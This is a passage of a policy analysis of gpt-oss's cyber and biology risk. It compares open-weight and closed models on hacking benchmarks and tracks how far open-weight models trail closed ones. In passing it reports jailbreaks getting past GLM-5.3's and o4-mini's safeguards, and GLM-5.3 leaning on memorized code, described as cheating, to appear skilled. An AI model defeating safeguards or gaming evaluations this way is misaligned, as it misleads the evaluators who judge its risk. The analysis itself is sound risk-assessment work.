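Greenblatt objected that comparing models could lead developers to lower each other's standards. He argued that the total danger posed by models of this strength matters more than whether one is better than another. If each company may publish a model as dangerous as any its competitors have already published, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them, and the others can publish dangerous models by waiting for it to do so first.

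The obvious reply is that OpenAI can't lower the total risk on its own by withholding its weights, because other developers quickly release substitutes. Two of the rival models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio tested gpt-oss but before OpenAI released it. An attacker would have lost very little if OpenAI had kept the gpt-oss weights private.

Which side is right depends largely on whether one company's releases influence what others do. If they don't, marginal risk covers all the harm a single company can prevent. If they do, an estimate of marginal risk should include the risk from later releases that the model encourages, which OpenAI's comparison of test scores leaves out. Governments can set rules for every developer at once, so total risk is the more useful measure for them.

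### Whether gpt-oss advanced open-weight hacking ability

OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss does not significantly advance the frontier covers only biology. In cyber, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. That is a reasonable way to test whether gpt-oss reaches the High capability level, but it does not measure what gpt-oss added to the models people could already download. Even so, the paper refers to its "estimation of the marginal bio- and cyber-risk" and concludes that the marginal risk of the release is small.

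CAISI's results suggest that gpt-oss did add to what earlier models could do on cyber tasks. It scored higher than all three DeepSeek models on both cyber benchmarks. R1-0528 is the most relevant comparison, because DeepSeek released V3.1 about two weeks after gpt-oss. gpt-oss led R1-0528 by 14 points on Cybench, or between five and six of 40 tasks, and by 6.2 points on CVE-Bench, or about one of 15 tasks.

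A difference of one task is too small to mean anything. The Cybench lead is harder to judge because its significance depends on which tasks each model solved, and CAISI has not published that. Suppose each model either always or never solves a given task. If gpt-oss solved every task R1-0528 did and six more, a split at least that lopsided would arise by chance about 3% of the time between equally good models. If gpt-oss solved ten tasks that R1-0528 failed and failed four that R1-0528 solved, the probability would be about 18%.

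A bigger problem is that NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, did not list Kimi K2 or any Qwen model for the September 2025 evaluation. Those were the open-weight rivals that did best on some of OpenAI's biology tests. Without them, CAISI's results can't show that gpt-oss was ahead of every open-weight model.

CAISI later wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, improved on the previous open-weight frontier. In its table, Kimi did so on seven of the eight benchmarks, but gpt-oss still had the best open-weight score on Cybench. Most likely, gpt-oss improved on earlier open-weight models a little on hacking puzzles, and perhaps not at all on exploiting real software. It was also much smaller than R1-0528, so it made this level of skill available on cheaper machines.

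### How the gap has changed since

AISI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by comparing the release dates of models that perform about equally well. The gap is roughly how long network defenders have to prepare before attackers can download a similar model without safeguards.

AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It ran those tests internally and does not name the models. gpt-oss came out during that period, so AISI may have tested it, but nothing published confirms this.

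If AISI did test gpt-oss, the model probably looked weaker than it had in OpenAI's tests. Lagging closed models by 6 to 10 months would put it level with those from October 2024 to February 2025. OpenAI found that the fine-tuned version scored within 3 points of o3 on professional-level hacking challenges, and o3 was less than four months older than gpt-oss.

By July 2026 AISI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as two closed models released four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

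Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was 6 to 7 months behind. NIST estimated about four months for the same model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

| Source of estimate | Open-weight models | Skills covered | Months behind closed models |
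|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Not named (released January to September 2025) | Cyber | 6–10 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five areas, including cyber | About 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
| NIST, September 2026, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |

The estimates use different tests, so the table is weak evidence that the gap is still shrinking. Two estimates for the same model differ by two or three months, but both are well under a year.

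Open-weight models have meanwhile become much better at long attacks. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, an attack that takes 32 steps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model of any kind to do so only three months earlier.

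One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 is reliable. But the institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. In August 2025, no model that OpenAI tested could complete even an easy cyber range unaided.

Kimi K3 was weaker at building exploits. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never got as far as running its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks but solved none of the tasks in Irregular's hardest set.

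GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, narrowed that gap as well. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be due to chance. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

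Irregular, which does not sell a model of its own, also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model it had tested. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test, the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code. It used code memorized from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so some of its apparent skill at finding flaws may come from memorization.

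Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai based that decision on absolute risk, though it only postponed the release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) later reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

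Newer models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 make gpt-oss's marginal cyberattack risk much smaller than it was in 2025. Someone who can run one of them has little reason to attack a network with gpt-oss, whose main remaining advantage is that it runs on modest hardware.

### What trailing a closed model proves

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, trailing the best closed models in cyber was good evidence that a model was below OpenAI's High threshold, because OpenAI had judged all of those models to be well below it. This did not hold in biology, where OpenAI had been treating ChatGPT agent as High since July 2025, so a model could trail it and still be High. The biology comparison therefore depends on o3 in particular, which OpenAI had placed below the threshold.

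The cyber comparison has since lost its value too. OpenAI reasoned that gpt-oss must be below High because it was weaker than o3. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, later matched GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short tasks, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. By the same reasoning, GLM-5.2 should count as High, or at least as too close to call, even though it was about four months behind the frontier at the time.

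The dates also fit this. GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February 2026, and adding AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months gives June to September. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came out between June and August.

Closed models have also moved further ahead in absolute terms. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. An open-weight model could be far behind them and still be very dangerous.

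Safeguards further complicate the comparison because they can limit what an attacker gets from a closed model, whereas an attacker can use everything an open-weight model is able to do. In biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3 or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. This assumes that o3's safeguards offer almost no protection. If they offer some, gpt-oss gave attackers more than the comparison suggests. OpenAI had turned down an urgent recommendation to study this.

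The assumption has become less realistic as closed models' safeguards have improved. The jailbreak that NBC News used nearly always worked on o4-mini but never on GPT-5. The techniques that Fasano and colleagues used against GLM-5.3 failed against Anthropic's protected models. An attacker can now get more help from an open-weight model than from a more capable closed one.

How much harm this leads to is a separate dispute. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos Preview's weights had become public that April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light that October, he largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but admitted he was nervous about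 it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

If Lambert is even roughly right about Mythos, the absolute cyber risk from gpt-oss, a far weaker model, was probably small. In that case, both standards support OpenAI's decision on cyber. Neither Lambert's argument nor AISI's estimates apply to biology, where a single successful attack could kill far more people and there is no comparable record of real attacks to check the predictions against.
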